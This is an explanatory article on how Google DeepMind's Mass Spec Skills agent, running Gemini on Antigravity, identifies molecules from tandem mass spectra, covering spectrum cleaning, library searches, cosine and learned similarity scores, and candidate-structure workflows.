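# How Google's Mass Spec Skills agent identifies molecules from tandem mass spectra

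## What a tandem mass spectrum shows and why most go unidentified

Mass spectrometry identifies molecules by weighing them. An instrument gives the molecules in a sample an electric charge and measures the masses of the resulting ions. In tandem mass spectrometry (MS/MS), it also breaks selected ions apart and measures the masses of the pieces. Laboratories use the technique to look for drugs in blood, pollutants in soil and potential medicines in plants. The instrument records a spectrum in a fraction of a second, but working out which molecule produced it takes far longer, and most spectra are never identified.

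On 25 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Mass Spec Skills, a plugin meant to automate much of that work. It runs on Antigravity, Google's platform for AI agents, which are language models that plan steps, run software and act on the results. Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues (2026) write in *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity* that the plugin combines the chemical reasoning of Gemini, Google's language model, with established mass-spectrometry tools. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌推出 Mass Spec Skills 质谱识别工具*, published on the Chinese news site DoNews, that the agent can propose a structure for an unidentified spectrum from a single written request and lay out the evidence for a chemist to review.

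### From a sample to a list of peaks

A drop of blood or a leaf extract contains many small molecules, so the laboratory first has to separate them, usually by liquid chromatography. A pump pushes the dissolved sample through a narrow column packed with fine particles. Molecules that cling to the particles move more slowly and come out later. The time a molecule takes to come out is called its retention time.

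The liquid leaving the column enters an ion source, which in most such instruments turns it into a fine, electrically charged spray. As the droplets evaporate, they leave behind charged molecules, or ions. The molecules need a charge because the instrument moves and sorts them with electric or magnetic fields and cannot detect neutral ones. It measures each ion's mass-to-charge ratio (m/z), which is the ion's mass divided by its number of charges. Most small molecules carry a single charge, so in practice m/z is the ion's mass in daltons (Da), a unit close to the mass of one hydrogen atom.

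The instrument first scans all the intact ions arriving at that moment, then isolates one kind, the precursor ion. *Propagating annotations of molecular networks using in silico fragmentation*, a paper on computer-aided identification, describes the next stage, in which the instrument accelerates the isolated ions into a chamber of gas such as helium, where collisions heat them until some of their bonds break. A second scan of the charged fragments produces the tandem mass spectrum, a list of the fragments' mass-to-charge ratios (m/z) and intensities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this pattern a chemical fingerprint and draws it as a bar chart, with the height of each bar showing a fragment's relative abundance.

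The instrument does all this without supervision. One analysis in *Open access repository-scale propagated nearest neighbor suspect spectral library for untargeted metabolomics* (Bittremieux, Avalon and colleagues, 2023) used spectra of brain tissue from 514 people. After each full scan, the instrument fragmented the five most abundant ions, then ignored each of them for 30 seconds so that scarcer ones would also yield a spectrum. Nobody had to know in advance what was in the tissue. Chemists call this an untargeted experiment, and such experiments produce many unidentified spectra.

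### Reading the spectrum of caffeine

Caffeine (C8H10N4O2) has a neutral mass of 194.0804 Da, calculated from the most common isotope of each element. In the ion source it usually picks up a proton, which weighs 1.0073 Da, so the precursor ion appears at m/z 195.0877. The form in which a molecule carries its charge is called its adduct, and chemists write this one as [M+H]+, where M is the molecule. Caffeine can also pick up a sodium ion and appear at m/z 217.0696. An analyst who mistook that signal for a protonated molecule would search for a compound of mass 216.0623 Da, which may not be in the sample.

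When protonated caffeine breaks apart, two of the fragments that appear are these:

| m/z | Formula of the ion | Neutral loss from the ion in the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 195.0877 | C8H11N4O2+ (precursor) | |
| 138.0662 | C6H8N3O+ | 57.0215, C2H3NO (methyl isocyanate) |
| 110.0713 | C5H8N3+ | 27.9949, CO (carbon monoxide) |

The instrument supplies only the first column and the intensities. The rest is interpretation. Assigning a formula or substructure to a peak is called peak annotation. The third column is inferred indirectly. The detector cannot register a fragment that leaves without a charge, but the fragment's mass can be calculated from the difference between two ions that it does detect. This difference is called the neutral loss.

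Carbon monoxide, nitrogen gas and ethylene all weigh 28 Da to the nearest whole number, but their exact masses are 27.9949, 28.0061 and 28.0313, and only the first fits the gap between caffeine's two fragments. Since no measurement is perfect, software needs a limit on the error it accepts. Analysts state this limit, called the mass tolerance, in parts per million (ppm). The error in ppm is the measured mass minus the theoretical mass, divided by the theoretical mass and multiplied by a million. The theoretical value for protonated caffeine is 195.0877, so a reading of 195.0883 is off by about 3 ppm. With a tolerance of 5 ppm, the software would accept any reading within about 0.001 of the theoretical value. 杨 reports that users of Mass Spec Skills state the instrument's tolerance in ordinary language along with the task.

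Even a perfectly measured mass leads only to a molecular formula, which many molecules can share. Molecules with the same formula are called isomers, and they have the same exact mass. Isocaffeine, for example, is an isomer of caffeine with one methyl group attached to a different nitrogen. The number of isomers grows quickly with molecular size. *JESTR*, a paper on ranking possible structures for a spectrum, reports 44,374 known structures with the formula C12H18N2O2. Fragments may distinguish isomers, though some isomers break into nearly the same pieces.

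Software needs molecular structures written as text. One common format, SMILES, lists the atoms and bonds in a line; caffeine is `CN1C=NC2=C1C(=O)N(C(=O)N2C)C`. Another is the InChIKey, a fixed-length identifier, which for caffeine is `RYYVLZVUVIJVGH-UHFFFAOYSA-N`. Its first 14 characters encode which atoms are connected to which, but not their arrangement in space. *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in MS/MS Structural Elucidation* (Asher, Stienstra and colleagues, 2026) counted a language model's answer as correct if those 14 characters matched, because MS/MS alone cannot separate molecules that differ only in spatial arrangement.

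### Libraries of spectra and databases of structures

The quickest way to identify a spectrum is to find a similar one already recorded from a known compound. A spectral library is a collection of these reference spectra. According to *The Proteomics Standards Initiative Standardized Formats for Spectral Libraries*, library builders usually inject a pure compound into the instrument, so that there is no doubt which molecule produced the spectrum. NIST, some academic groups and instrument makers build libraries this way.

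The 2026 edition of NIST's tandem library covers 68,635 compounds, a third more than the 2023 edition. It holds 3.2 million spectra, or about 47 for each compound. The repetition is useful because the same molecule fragments differently depending on its adduct, the instrument and the collision energy. Coverage is still uneven, with 60,178 protonated precursor ions but only 26,100 deprotonated ones, the form that many acids take when the instrument records negative ions. The library can therefore include a compound but lack the form of it found in a sample.

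Unlike a spectral library, a structure database lists known chemical structures, most of which have no measured spectrum. Adding an entry doesn't require a physical sample. PubChem, the public database run by the US National Institutes of Health, lists about 100 million compounds. Asher and colleagues put the typical spectral library at between 10,000 and 100,000 distinct structures. Even at the top of that range, a library covers about one in a thousand of the compounds in PubChem.

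The compounds in libraries also correspond poorly to what samples contain. Fewer than 10% of the reference spectra in public and commercial libraries have been found in public experimental data, according to Bittremieux and colleagues. A likely reason is that library builders can measure only compounds they can obtain in pure form, and many products of plant, microbial and human metabolism are not for sale.

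### How many spectra find a match

Spectral libraries can annotate about 5% of measured spectra on average and about 10% of those from human samples, according to 杨's report on DeepMind's release. Those figures are several years older than the plugin. Bittremieux and colleagues gave both in 2023 for library searches of untargeted data, citing a 2022 review by Bittremieux, Wang and Dorrestein, *The critical role that spectral libraries play in capturing the metabolomics community*.

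Libraries have grown since 2022, so the averages may now be somewhat higher, but later work does not point to a large change. *Plant single-cell metabolomics and metabolite imaging*, a review from November 2026, puts the share of signals that can be matched to known metabolites at roughly 2% to 15%, depending on the dataset. In *Functional metabolomics of the human scalp*, from 2024, library matching annotated 2% to 4% of the signals in each dataset, and the share reached 9% to 10% only when the search also accepted spectra that resembled a library entry with a shift in mass. Both sources count features (distinct ion signals), while the older figures count spectra, so the comparison is rough.

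Chemists call the unannotated remainder the "dark matter" of metabolomics, the study of the small molecules in living things. *A Perspective on Unintentional Fragments and Their Impact on the Dark Metabolome* (El Abiead, Mohanty and colleagues, 2025) reserves "dark matter" for signals that an experiment detected but nobody could annotate. It uses "dark metabolome" for the unknown molecules themselves, including those that the instrument missed. The number of signals differs from the number of molecules because one molecule can produce dozens of ion signals, and in extreme cases more than 100. These include adducts, clusters of two or more molecules, and in-source fragments, which break off before the instrument selects any ions. For instance, if caffeine lost methyl isocyanate in the ion source, the first scan would show an ion at 138.0662 that looked like a separate compound. An annotation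 rate of 5% of spectra therefore does not mean that chemists recognise only 5% of the molecules.

Researchers disagree about how much of the dark matter consists of such by-products. El Abiead and colleagues discuss a study of some 931,000 known molecules that attributed about 70% of the ions recorded without deliberate fragmentation to in-source fragments, and inferred that much of the unknown material might be an artefact. Chi, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic pre-annotation explains the “dark matter” in LC-MS metabolomics*, examined 61 public datasets and put in-source fragments at less than 10% of features. Their figure is the better guide to ordinary samples because it comes from metabolomics studies, while the other comes from measurements of known compounds. Chi, Mitchell and colleagues agree that there are far fewer compounds than signals, but conclude that most signals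 come from real compounds and that most of those compounds remain unidentified.

Some spectra are too poor to interpret because they contain only a few fragments, hardly rise above the noise, or mix the fragments of two precursor ions that the instrument isolated together. But 杨 reports that many unannotated signals come from molecules that are already in public chemical databases and lack only a reference spectrum. A search that starts from known structures can find these molecules, whereas a library search cannot, however good the measurement. Mass Spec Skills could help most with this group.

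### The analyst's routine

Analytical chemists can do such a search by hand. They first search spectral libraries for a reference spectrum whose peaks closely resemble the measured ones. If they find none, they work out the molecular formula from the exact mass of the precursor ion and retrieve the known structures with that formula from a structure database. Each of these is a candidate structure, meaning a possible source of the spectrum. Finally, they compare each candidate with the measured fragments and discard those that could not have produced them.

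This is a reasonable use of an expert's time for a single important spectrum, but a whole dataset is difficult even for a team of experts. In *Multilaboratory Untargeted Mass Spectrometry Metabolomics Collaboration to Identify Bottlenecks* (2025), several expert teams analysed the same data from the medicinal plant *Withania somnifera*, each with its own methods. Each team reported only about 40% of the analytes in the final consensus table. Online databases lacked spectra for many of the plant's compounds, so the teams had to add information by hand from published papers, particularly for the withanolides, a family of steroid-like molecules characteristic of the plant.

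A single study commonly produces thousands of spectra. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each, which would be quick for a spectrum with no library match, would need more than 800 hours for 5,000 spectra, or about five months of full-time work. Public archives hold far more. Bittremieux and colleagues drew on 521 million tandem mass spectra from 1,335 projects, an average of about 390,000 per project. Many of those are repeat measurements of the same ion, which software can merge, but an analyst would still have to work through the shorter list.

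## What the agent is made of: Gemini, Antigravity, skills and databases

Programs already exist for every stage of this routine, but using them in turn is slow because an analyst has to choose the settings, decide whether each result is good enough to continue, and pass it to the next program. Mass Spec Skills gives that work to an agent. Gemini plans the analysis and interprets the results, and Antigravity runs the programs Gemini calls for. The skills are written procedures for Gemini to follow, while outside software and databases supply the calculations and data.

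### Gemini and Antigravity

A language model on its own only produces text, so Gemini needs other software to run programs for it. Antigravity does this by treating some of Gemini's output as commands, carrying them out and returning the results as text for Gemini to read. Gemini then writes its next command, and the cycle continues until it has an answer.

Google offers Antigravity as a development platform, but scientists also use it for research. *谷歌Antigravity平台加速抗菌肽新药研发* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes a search for antimicrobial peptides, short protein-like molecules that kill microbes. Researchers set the goal and the strategy, while the agent queried databases, analysed structures and summarised papers. A search across separate databases that used to take days took a single session. Laboratory tests of the resulting candidate were still under way in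 October 2026.

The division of labour in mass spectrometry is similar. According to *97%的识别准确率，DeepMind让AI从质谱碎片中识别未知分子* (2026), a ScienceAI article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), specialist programs calculate, search and check structures. Gemini arranges the steps, combines the programs' output and explains how the evidence fits together.

DeepMind used the same design three weeks earlier for Cheminformatics Skills, a set of skills for drug design. *Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics Skills 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum, describes a demonstration in which the agent went from a literature search to new variants of a lung cancer drug in about an hour. The language model planned and reasoned, and RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, did the molecular calculations. The agent also trained four models to predict how the compounds would perform, but correct calculations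 did not guarantee good predictions. On 15 to 17 compounds left out of the training, the best model explained 38% of the variation, and the worst did less well than guessing the average.

The agent's language model can be swapped for another. DeepMind tested Mass Spec Skills with the lightweight Gemini 3.8 Flash and two larger models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, and all three were about equally accurate once they had the skills.

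### How a skill works

A skill is a folder of files. Google DeepMind documents the format in its public Science Skills repository, which has skills for tasks such as querying scientific databases and searching the literature. Each folder contains a main file called SKILL.md and a subfolder of scripts, and some also contain reference documents. SKILL.md begins with a short header that gives the skill's name and describes when to use it. The header is written in YAML, a simple format for labelled fields, and is followed by detailed instructions in ordinary prose.

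The header lets an agent choose a skill without reading all of them in full. An agent may have dozens installed, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent starts each session with only the skills' names and descriptions. If a request fits a description, the agent opens that skill's SKILL.md and follows the instructions. It reads a reference document or runs a script only when the instructions call for it.

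The model chooses a skill from its description, not by a fixed rule, so the wording matters. Tessl's *science skills*, a directory page for the repository, reproduces the description of a skill that retrieves protein structures predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold system. The skill is for requests that include an accession ID from the protein database UniProt. If the user has only a protein's name, the agent should ask for the ID first. Many species have a protein of the same name, and a wrong guess would carry over into every later step. Similarly, in mass spectrometry, an agent that mistook a negative-ion spectrum for a positive-ion one would usually get the molecule's mass wrong by about 2 Da, and every formula it considered would be wrong too.

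The scripts are already written, so the model does not have to write a new program for each run. They also handle some of the installation. Google DeepMind's *Science Skills Common* describes a package of shared code that includes functions for sending web requests. Each skill lists the package in a script header, and a tool called uv installs it on first use. IT之家's *准确率从 4% 暴涨至 97%！谷歌 DeepMind 给 AI 装上“化学外挂”，解锁质谱分析技能* (2026) reports that users of Mass Spec Skills do not have to configure the underlying programs, and a similar arrangement may explain why.

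Another group's public skill for matchms, an open-source library for processing and comparing spectra, gives an idea of what such a folder can do. Scripps AI Enablement's *Identify an unknown compound from an MS/MS spectrum* recommends the skill for consistency, since two analysts who process the same file by hand get different annotations. With the skill, the agent should produce a table that lists the closest library matches for each spectrum, with each match's similarity score, number of matching peaks and InChIKey. It should also record the cleaning and tolerance settings so that someone else can repeat the run. The guide treats a high-scoring match as a hypothesis that still needs confirmation.

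It is unclear whether DeepMind has published the Mass Spec files in the same way. An AI-generated summary attached to IT之家's article calls Mass Spec Skills an open-source tool, but the article says only that Google built it on the community's open-source tools. Neither 网易 nor EconoTimes' *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash Matches Frontier Models at 97% Accuracy* mentions a public copy. The earlier chemistry release is a reason not to assume one exists. According to *Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics Skills 출시*, the new RDKit-based skills were not visible in the Science Skills repository on 4 November, the day after DeepMind announced them, although it contained skills for looking up compounds in PubChem and in ChEMBL, a database of bioactive molecules.

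The files probably contain settings that affect the agent's answer, such as how similar a library spectrum must be before the agent accepts the match and stops searching. Anyone can inspect the code of matchms or RDKit, but that code does not show which settings the agent uses.

### The programs and databases

网易 names most of the tools in the workflow. IT之家 and EconoTimes describe many of the same steps but don't name the programs, so the list below relies on 网易 alone.

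| Step | Program or database | Named by |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the spectrum | matchms | 网易 |
| Search spectral libraries | GNPS and MoNA | 网易 |
| Calculate the similarity of two spectra | not named | |
| Work out the molecular formula | SIRIUS | 网易 |
| Retrieve known structures with that formula | PubChem | 网易 |
| Analyse fragments and neutral losses | MAGMa and MetFrag | 网易 |
| Compare the chemical groups in the remaining candidates | not named | |
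| Check the structure's validity, exact mass and formula | RDKit | 网易 |
| Draw the structures and write the report | not named | |

GNPS is a public platform where researchers share spectra, especially of natural products, and MoNA (MassBank of North America) is a public spectral library. 网易 gives these two as examples, so the agent may search others. The article does not mention NIST's library, which laboratories have to buy. A laboratory with a copy could find matches that the agent misses. MoNA also supplied the spectra for DeepMind's accuracy test, so the agent could search the library that the test spectra came from.

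SIRIUS works out formulas from the precursor's mass and the pattern of its fragments. MAGMa and MetFrag are designed to break up a given structure on the computer and match the pieces to the measured peaks. 网易's account says they run before the PubChem search, but they would need candidate structures first, so the table lists them after PubChem. The agent may also go back and forth between the two steps.

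Matchms can calculate similarity scores and RDKit can draw structures, so the agent may also use them for steps where the table names no tool. To compare chemical groups, the agent could run a calculation in RDKit or rely on Gemini to read the structures. A chemist would want to know which, because RDKit applies the same rule every time and a language model may not.

### One request from start to finish

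A run starts with a request in ordinary language. A chemist might attach a file and write, "Identify the compound in this negative-ion spectrum, with a mass tolerance of 5 ppm." Gemini chooses the skills it needs and chains them, feeding the output of one into the next. It cleans the spectrum, then searches the libraries as an analyst would, and turns to formulas and candidate structures only if it finds no reliable match.

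网易 describes DeepMind's demonstration of this longer route, which used a spectrum of negative ions. Cleaning reduced the raw data from 1,761 peaks to 19. SIRIUS proposed the formula C20H21ClN6O, with a mass error of −1.5 ppm. Two fragments stood out, at m/z 162.1037 and 232.0283. The heavier one then lost hydrogen chloride (HCl) and isocyanic acid (HNCO). The loss of HNCO suggested a urea group in the middle of the molecule, where a carbon atom is double-bonded to oxygen and has a nitrogen atom on either side.

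PubChem held 845 structures with that formula. Some could account for 14 peaks, which made up 97.7% of the fragment intensity, but were chemically unlikely. For instance, a structure with no urea group has no reasonable way to lose HNCO. The agent therefore examined which chemical groups each candidate contained and how they were connected. That left five candidates, all with a urea group but with their parts joined at different positions. The agent used the other fragments to choose among them.

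A high score for explained peaks was therefore not enough to settle the answer, and the agent had to judge which fragmentations were plausible. The final RDKit check could not have replaced that judgement. RDKit can catch an impossible structure or a wrong formula, but all 845 candidates had the right formula and mass, so a wrong isomer would have passed. 网易 does not name the compound the agent chose or mention a separate measurement that confirmed it.

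The run ends with a report for a chemist to review. IT之家 describes it as a complete, auditable account of the evidence, and 网易 adds that the agent draws the structures. In the demonstration, DeepMind showed the two most likely isomers side by side, which lets a reviewer see the fragments that favour one over the other. If no database holds the molecule, the agent can still report a predicted formula and a table of annotated peaks. EconoTimes stresses that without a usable library spectrum, the result is a set of candidates for a chemist to assess, not confirmation of a new molecule.

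The calculations and database searches in the agent's report are easier to trust than Gemini's reasoning. A reviewer can recalculate a mass or repeat a PubChem search and should get the same result, unless the database has changed. But when Gemini explains why a fragment rules out a structure, a chemist has to judge whether the argument is sound.

IT之家 reports that users can also run each stage on its own for small everyday jobs, such as removing noise from a spectrum, annotating its peaks or comparing isomers. A chemist who already suspects two particular isomers could go straight to the comparison.

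### Why software does the calculations

According to IT之家, a language model alone cannot do all the exact mass calculations, searches through millions of compounds and simulations of breaking bonds that the workflow depends on.

A mistake in the third decimal place of a mass could lead to the wrong formula. The formula from the demonstration, C20H21ClN6O, has a mass of 396.1465 Da. Another possible formula, C24H25ClO3, has a mass of 396.1492 Da, which differs by only 0.0027 Da, or about 7 ppm. A current language model will usually add the atomic masses in one formula correctly, but an analysis can involve thousands of these sums, and nothing in the generated text marks a wrong digit. A short program adds the masses correctly every time and takes very little computation.

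Searching is difficult for a model because it does not store a complete list of compounds such as PubChem, though it may have learned well-known molecules from its training data. If the model were asked for every known structure with the formula C20H21ClN6O, it would probably leave out most of the 845 and might include made-up ones. Omissions would be particularly harmful because the agent cannot later choose a structure that is missing from the list. A database query returns every matching entry, with an identifier that a chemist can look up.

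Simulating fragmentation takes many calculations. A molecule with 30 breakable bonds has 435 different pairs of bonds, so 845 candidates of that size would have more than 367,000 pairs to try. A program can work through them all and compare the mass of each resulting piece with the measured peaks, whereas a model that reasons in words would have to pick a few breaks that seemed likely.

Working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum would be hard even with perfect arithmetic. In *How well can off-the-shelf LLMs elucidate molecular structures from mass spectra*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to complex fragmentation patterns and the vast diversity of possible molecules. In DeepMind's test, each of the three Gemini models identified fewer than 4% of the compounds when given only the list of peaks.

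### Availability

Google developed Mass Spec Skills with analytical chemists. IT之家 reports that users download the Antigravity app and install the Mass Spec plugin, and that businesses can sign in with their Google Cloud credentials. Google is also offering 10,000 scientists six months of free access to Antigravity's highest usage tier. Applicants must show they are eligible, and Google is granting access in stages. Google was already taking applications for what appears to be the same offer when it released Cheminformatics Skills, so the offer is not specific to mass spectrometry.

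## Cleaning a spectrum and searching reference libraries

The agent has to remove the peaks that did not come from the molecule before it compares a spectrum with a library. In DeepMind's demonstration, these peaks made up nearly the whole spectrum. 网易 does not report which matchms filters or thresholds the agent uses, so the settings described here come from published workflows and are only examples.

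### Removing noise

In *Denoising Search doubles the number of metabolite and exposome annotations*, Kong, Shen and colleagues (2024) distinguish two sources of false peaks. Electronic noise comes from the instrument's circuits and signal processing, and appears as many low peaks of nearly equal height. Chemical noise consists of real fragments of the wrong molecule. The instrument usually isolates every ion within a window 1 to 5 Da wide, so another compound of similar mass can fragment along with the precursor. The peaks from its fragments can be any height.

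The usual remedy is a simple cut-off. Software first normalises the spectrum by dividing every intensity by that of the tallest peak (the base peak), so that strong and weak spectra can be compared. The example code in K-Dense's *matchms skill*, which Scripps AI Enablement tells users to install in its guide, then deletes every peak below 1% of the base peak. It also rejects any spectrum with fewer than five peaks.

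A 1% cut-off fails when the compound is scarce, because noise can then reach 30% of the base peak. Kong and colleagues measured 240 known compounds at amounts from 500 down to 0.02 picomoles and compared the weaker spectra with the strongest. They used entropy similarity, a score from 0 to 1 based on how much the spread of intensity across peaks grows when two spectra are merged. At 1 picomole, more than half of the spectra scored below 0.75, a common threshold for accepting a match. For 163 of the 181 compounds in one comparison, the 1% cut-off did not lower the amount needed for a match.

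Their own method checks whether each peak is chemically plausible. It first deletes groups of peaks with almost identical intensities, which real fragments rarely have. It then calculates the gap between the precursor and each remaining peak, and keeps the peak only if some part of the precursor's formula could account for the gap. For example, it would delete a peak at m/z 159.111 in a spectrum of caffeine, because the gap implies a loss of hydrogen chloride and caffeine contains no chlorine. In a very dilute sample of spermidine, a small molecule found in living cells, the three tallest peaks were chemical noise. Cleaning raised the spectrum's similarity to the reference from 0.24 to 0.95.

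This check requires a formula, which an analyst does not yet have for an unknown compound. Kong and colleagues therefore clean the spectrum separately for each formula in the library that fits the precursor's mass. Cleaning with a wrong formula usually removes real fragments, which lowers the score. The method increased the number of annotated compounds in blood plasma from Alzheimer's patients by 22% on one instrument and 45% on a faster one.

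Deleting real fragments can do more harm than leaving noise in. Two other cleaning methods in the same comparison came from protein research, where molecules break into many fragments. Small molecules often produce only a few, and the methods removed so many real fragments that 108 compounds with one method and 86 with the other no longer matched at amounts where their uncleaned spectra had.

Gupta, Qiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Comprehensive Curation and Harmonization of Small-Molecule MS/MS Libraries in Spectraverse* that removing electronic noise from public reference spectra made compounds slightly harder to tell apart. The two results are compatible because reference spectra mostly come from pure compounds and so contain less noise to remove, while Kong and colleagues saw the largest gains in very weak signals. The right amount of cleaning therefore depends on the spectrum, and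 a single threshold for a whole dataset will suit some spectra badly.

### Peaks near the precursor and wrong labels

A fragment of a singly charged precursor cannot weigh more than the precursor, so software can safely discard peaks well above the precursor's m/z. This rule does not apply to a doubly charged precursor, because a fragment that keeps only one charge can appear at a higher m/z than the precursor.

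Programs often remove the precursor's own peak as well. Every reference spectrum in the comparison already has the right precursor mass, so this peak would raise all the scores without helping to choose among them. K-Dense's example deletes every peak within 17 Da of the precursor, including any fragment formed by losing a methyl group (15.02 Da), which can be an important clue.

The labels attached to a spectrum need checking too, especially the adduct. De Jonge, Hecht and colleagues (2024) report in *Reproducible MS/MS library cleaning pipeline in matchms* that people who upload spectra to GNPS often leave the adduct field at its default, [M+H]+. Matchms can repair the label by trying common adducts until one fits both the compound's structure and the precursor's m/z. In a test on 413,314 library spectra, it chose the wrong adduct for about one in 4,000.

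The repair works only for library entries, whose structures are known. For an unknown, the adduct has to be supplied by the user or inferred from other ions in the full scan. For example, protonated and sodiated caffeine leave the column together and differ by 21.98 in m/z, so finding both ions helps identify each adduct.

### The cosine score

A library search starts by discarding every reference spectrum whose precursor m/z differs from the measured one by more than a set tolerance, typically 5 or 10 ppm. The program then pairs peaks in the measured spectrum with peaks in each remaining reference spectrum. If a peak has several possible matches, matchms first accepts the pair with the highest product of intensities, and it uses each peak only once.

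By default, Matchms pairs peaks up to 0.1 Da apart, which is loose for a modern instrument. The fragments an ion forms by losing either carbon monoxide or ethylene differ by only 0.036 Da, so the default would treat them as the same peak. A chemist who asks the agent for a tolerance of 5 ppm would want it to apply a similarly strict limit when pairing peaks.

The most common score for the paired spectra is the cosine similarity:

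score = Σ(A × B) ÷ √(ΣA² × ΣB²)

A and B are the weights of the peaks in the two spectra. The numerator includes only paired peaks, while the denominator includes all peaks, so unmatched peaks lower the score. The score ranges from 0, when the spectra share no peaks, to 1, when they have the same peaks in the same proportions. *Spectral similarity measures*, part of the documentation for mzmine, another open-source program, defines the weight of a peak as (m/z)ᵃ × (intensity)ᵇ. By default, matchms sets a to 0 and b to 1, so the weight equals the intensity.

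These two short peak lists are invented, and both have a precursor at m/z 250.00:

| m/z | Intensity in the measured spectrum | Intensity in the library spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| 100.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 150.00 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 180.00 | no peak | 0.4 |
| 200.00 | 0.2 | no peak |

The spectra share two peaks, so the top of the fraction is 1.0 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.15. The squared intensities add up to 1.29 for the measured spectrum and 1.25 for the library spectrum. The score is 1.15 ÷ √(1.29 × 1.25), or 0.91, which looks like a good match even though each spectrum has a peak that the other lacks.

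With a set to 1 and b to 0.5, the same lists score only 0.63. These weights give more influence to heavy fragments and to weak ones, where the two spectra disagree. Analysts often favour heavy fragments because they retain more of the molecule and so tend to be more distinctive. *Predicting in silico electron ionization mass spectra using quantum chemistry*, a study of a different kind of mass spectrum, uses a = 3 and b = 0.6. A reviewer therefore can't judge a reported score of 0.9 without knowing the weights.

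### Finding related compounds

If the library lacks the compound, it may still contain a close relative. The modified cosine score can find one because it matches peaks that have the same m/z, as before, or that differ in m/z by the same amount as the two precursors. The search has to drop the precursor filter, since a relative usually has a different mass.

Suppose the library has another invented compound, with a precursor at m/z 264.02, that has one more CH2 group than the unknown. Its peaks at 100.00, 164.02 and 214.02 have the same intensities as the measured peaks at 100.00, 150.00 and 200.00. The ordinary cosine pairs only the first peak and gives 0.78. The modified cosine also pairs the peaks of the two fragments that carry the extra group, and gives 1.00.

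The wrong compound's perfect score suggests that the two molecules share most of their structure and differ in the part retained by the heavier fragments. *SIMILE enables alignment of tandem mass spectra with statistical significance* gives a real example, in which two bile acids score 0.84. One has an extra hydroxyl group, and another hydroxyl group is in a different position.

*Comparison of Cosine, Modified Cosine, and Neutral Loss Based Spectrum Alignment* (2022) tested the scores on 10 million pairs of small-molecule spectra and found that the modified cosine detected related structures better than the other two. GNPS uses the modified cosine to draw molecular networks, in which lines connect similar spectra. An analyst who has identified one compound in a network can make an informed guess about the compounds connected to it.

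### Similarity scores learned from data

Cosine scores treat every peak as independent, although some fragments regularly occur together. Newer measures use machine learning to find these patterns. One of the best known is DreaMS, a neural network that turns a spectrum into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar molecules should get similar embeddings, so a program can compare two spectra by comparing their embeddings.

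Two of its developers explain the training in The Analytical Scientist's *Living the DreaMS* (2025). They trained the model to fill in hidden peaks in spectra and to predict which of two molecules would leave the chromatography column first. Neither task requires knowing what the molecules are, so the developers could use the vast stock of unidentified spectra. A first attempt with about 700 million spectra failed, probably because so many were noisy or repeated. Training succeeded with a selection of about 24 million.

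In *Nearest-neighbour baselines for fingerprint prediction from MS/MS spectra under different assumptions*, Khoo (2026) compared DreaMS with cosine scores. For each test spectrum, Khoo used each method to find the most similar reference spectrum, then scored the similarity of the two molecules' structures from 0 to 1. The results below are averages for MassSpecGym, a public benchmark.

| Reference spectra searched | Test compounds | Cosine | DreaMS |
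|---|---|---|---|
| All | Mostly present among the references | 0.740 | 0.895 |
| Same formula where available | Mostly present among the references | 0.933 | 0.945 |
| All | Mostly absent from the references | 0.235 | 0.299 |

DreaMS does much better than cosine when the search covers every reference spectrum, but most of that lead disappears when the program can restrict the search to the right formula. Khoo's cosine search also had no precursor filter. An ordinary library search has one, which excludes most compounds with a different formula, so replacing cosine with DreaMS would probably improve it less than the first row suggests. When the compound is absent from the library, a search with either score usually returns a molecule with a quite different structure.

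### The main libraries

NIST's commercial library is the most thoroughly checked of the large collections. Its tandem edition covered 7,020 compounds in 2012 and has grown nearly tenfold since. Gupta and colleagues note that some commercial libraries keep their spectra inside proprietary software, so an outside program such as matchms would be unable to search them even on a licensed computer.

The free GNPS library held 500,569 spectra in August 2023. De Jonge and colleagues cleaned the library and kept 448,485 of them. GNPS now runs the same software every 24 hours and offers the result for download.

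MassBank is another open library of contributed spectra, from both low- and high-resolution instruments. It already had more than 39,000 spectra in January 2013, according to *Applying Tandem Mass Spectral Libraries for Solving the Critical Assessment*. MoNA (MassBank of North America) combines collections from many contributors. Its downloads include spectra from GNPS, so an agent that searches both will find fewer distinct spectra than the sum of their totals. In 2024, Kong and colleagues counted about 2 million experimental spectra in MoNA, GNPS and NIST's 2023 library combined.

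A search can use only some of the spectra counted in totals like these. Gupta and colleagues gathered 1,672,217 spectra from GNPS, MoNA and smaller public sources, and kept only 488,630, from 44,237 different molecules. Many of the rejected spectra were near-duplicates or had rare adducts. Others were faulty, with every peak the same height or every fragment heavier than the precursor. NIST's 2026 edition alone covers about 50% more compounds than this cleaned public collection.

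### Why a high score can be wrong

A spectrum with few peaks can score well by chance. The matchms documentation gives an example of two spectra that score 0.83 with only one peak in common. Many searches therefore also require a minimum number of matching peaks. Gupta and colleagues required three when they searched spectra from human blood.

Collision energy can also distort the ranking. A low-energy collision may leave most of the signal in one large fragment, which a higher-energy collision breaks into smaller pieces. The right compound can therefore score poorly if the library has its spectrum only at a different energy, and a related compound measured at the same energy as the unknown may rank above it.

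Isomers are harder because better measurements may not separate them. Hecht, Skoryk and colleagues, in *Reproducible and scalable annotation of fragmentation spectra using the matchms Galaxy tools*, show a spectrum that scores 0.96 against both leucine and isoleucine, which are isomeric amino acids. Isoleucine had more matching peaks, 17 against 12, but only leucine had the right retention index, a standardised form of retention time. The spectrum came from gas chromatography, but the same problem arises in MS/MS. 杨 reports that Mass Spec Skills also can't distinguish some closely related isomers, which chemists have to separate by retention time, by how fast the ions drift through a gas, or by nuclear magnetic resonance.

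A library entry can also have the wrong structure. De Jonge and colleagues acknowledge that matchms misses this error if the wrong structure has the right mass, because the program does not check whether the structure could produce the fragments.

The false discovery rate is the share of accepted matches that are wrong. *Defining the limits of plant chemical space* cites a rate below 10% for entropy similarity at a threshold of 0.75, based on the research that introduced the score. That figure does not apply directly to a sample with many unknown compounds, because any match for a compound missing from the library is wrong.

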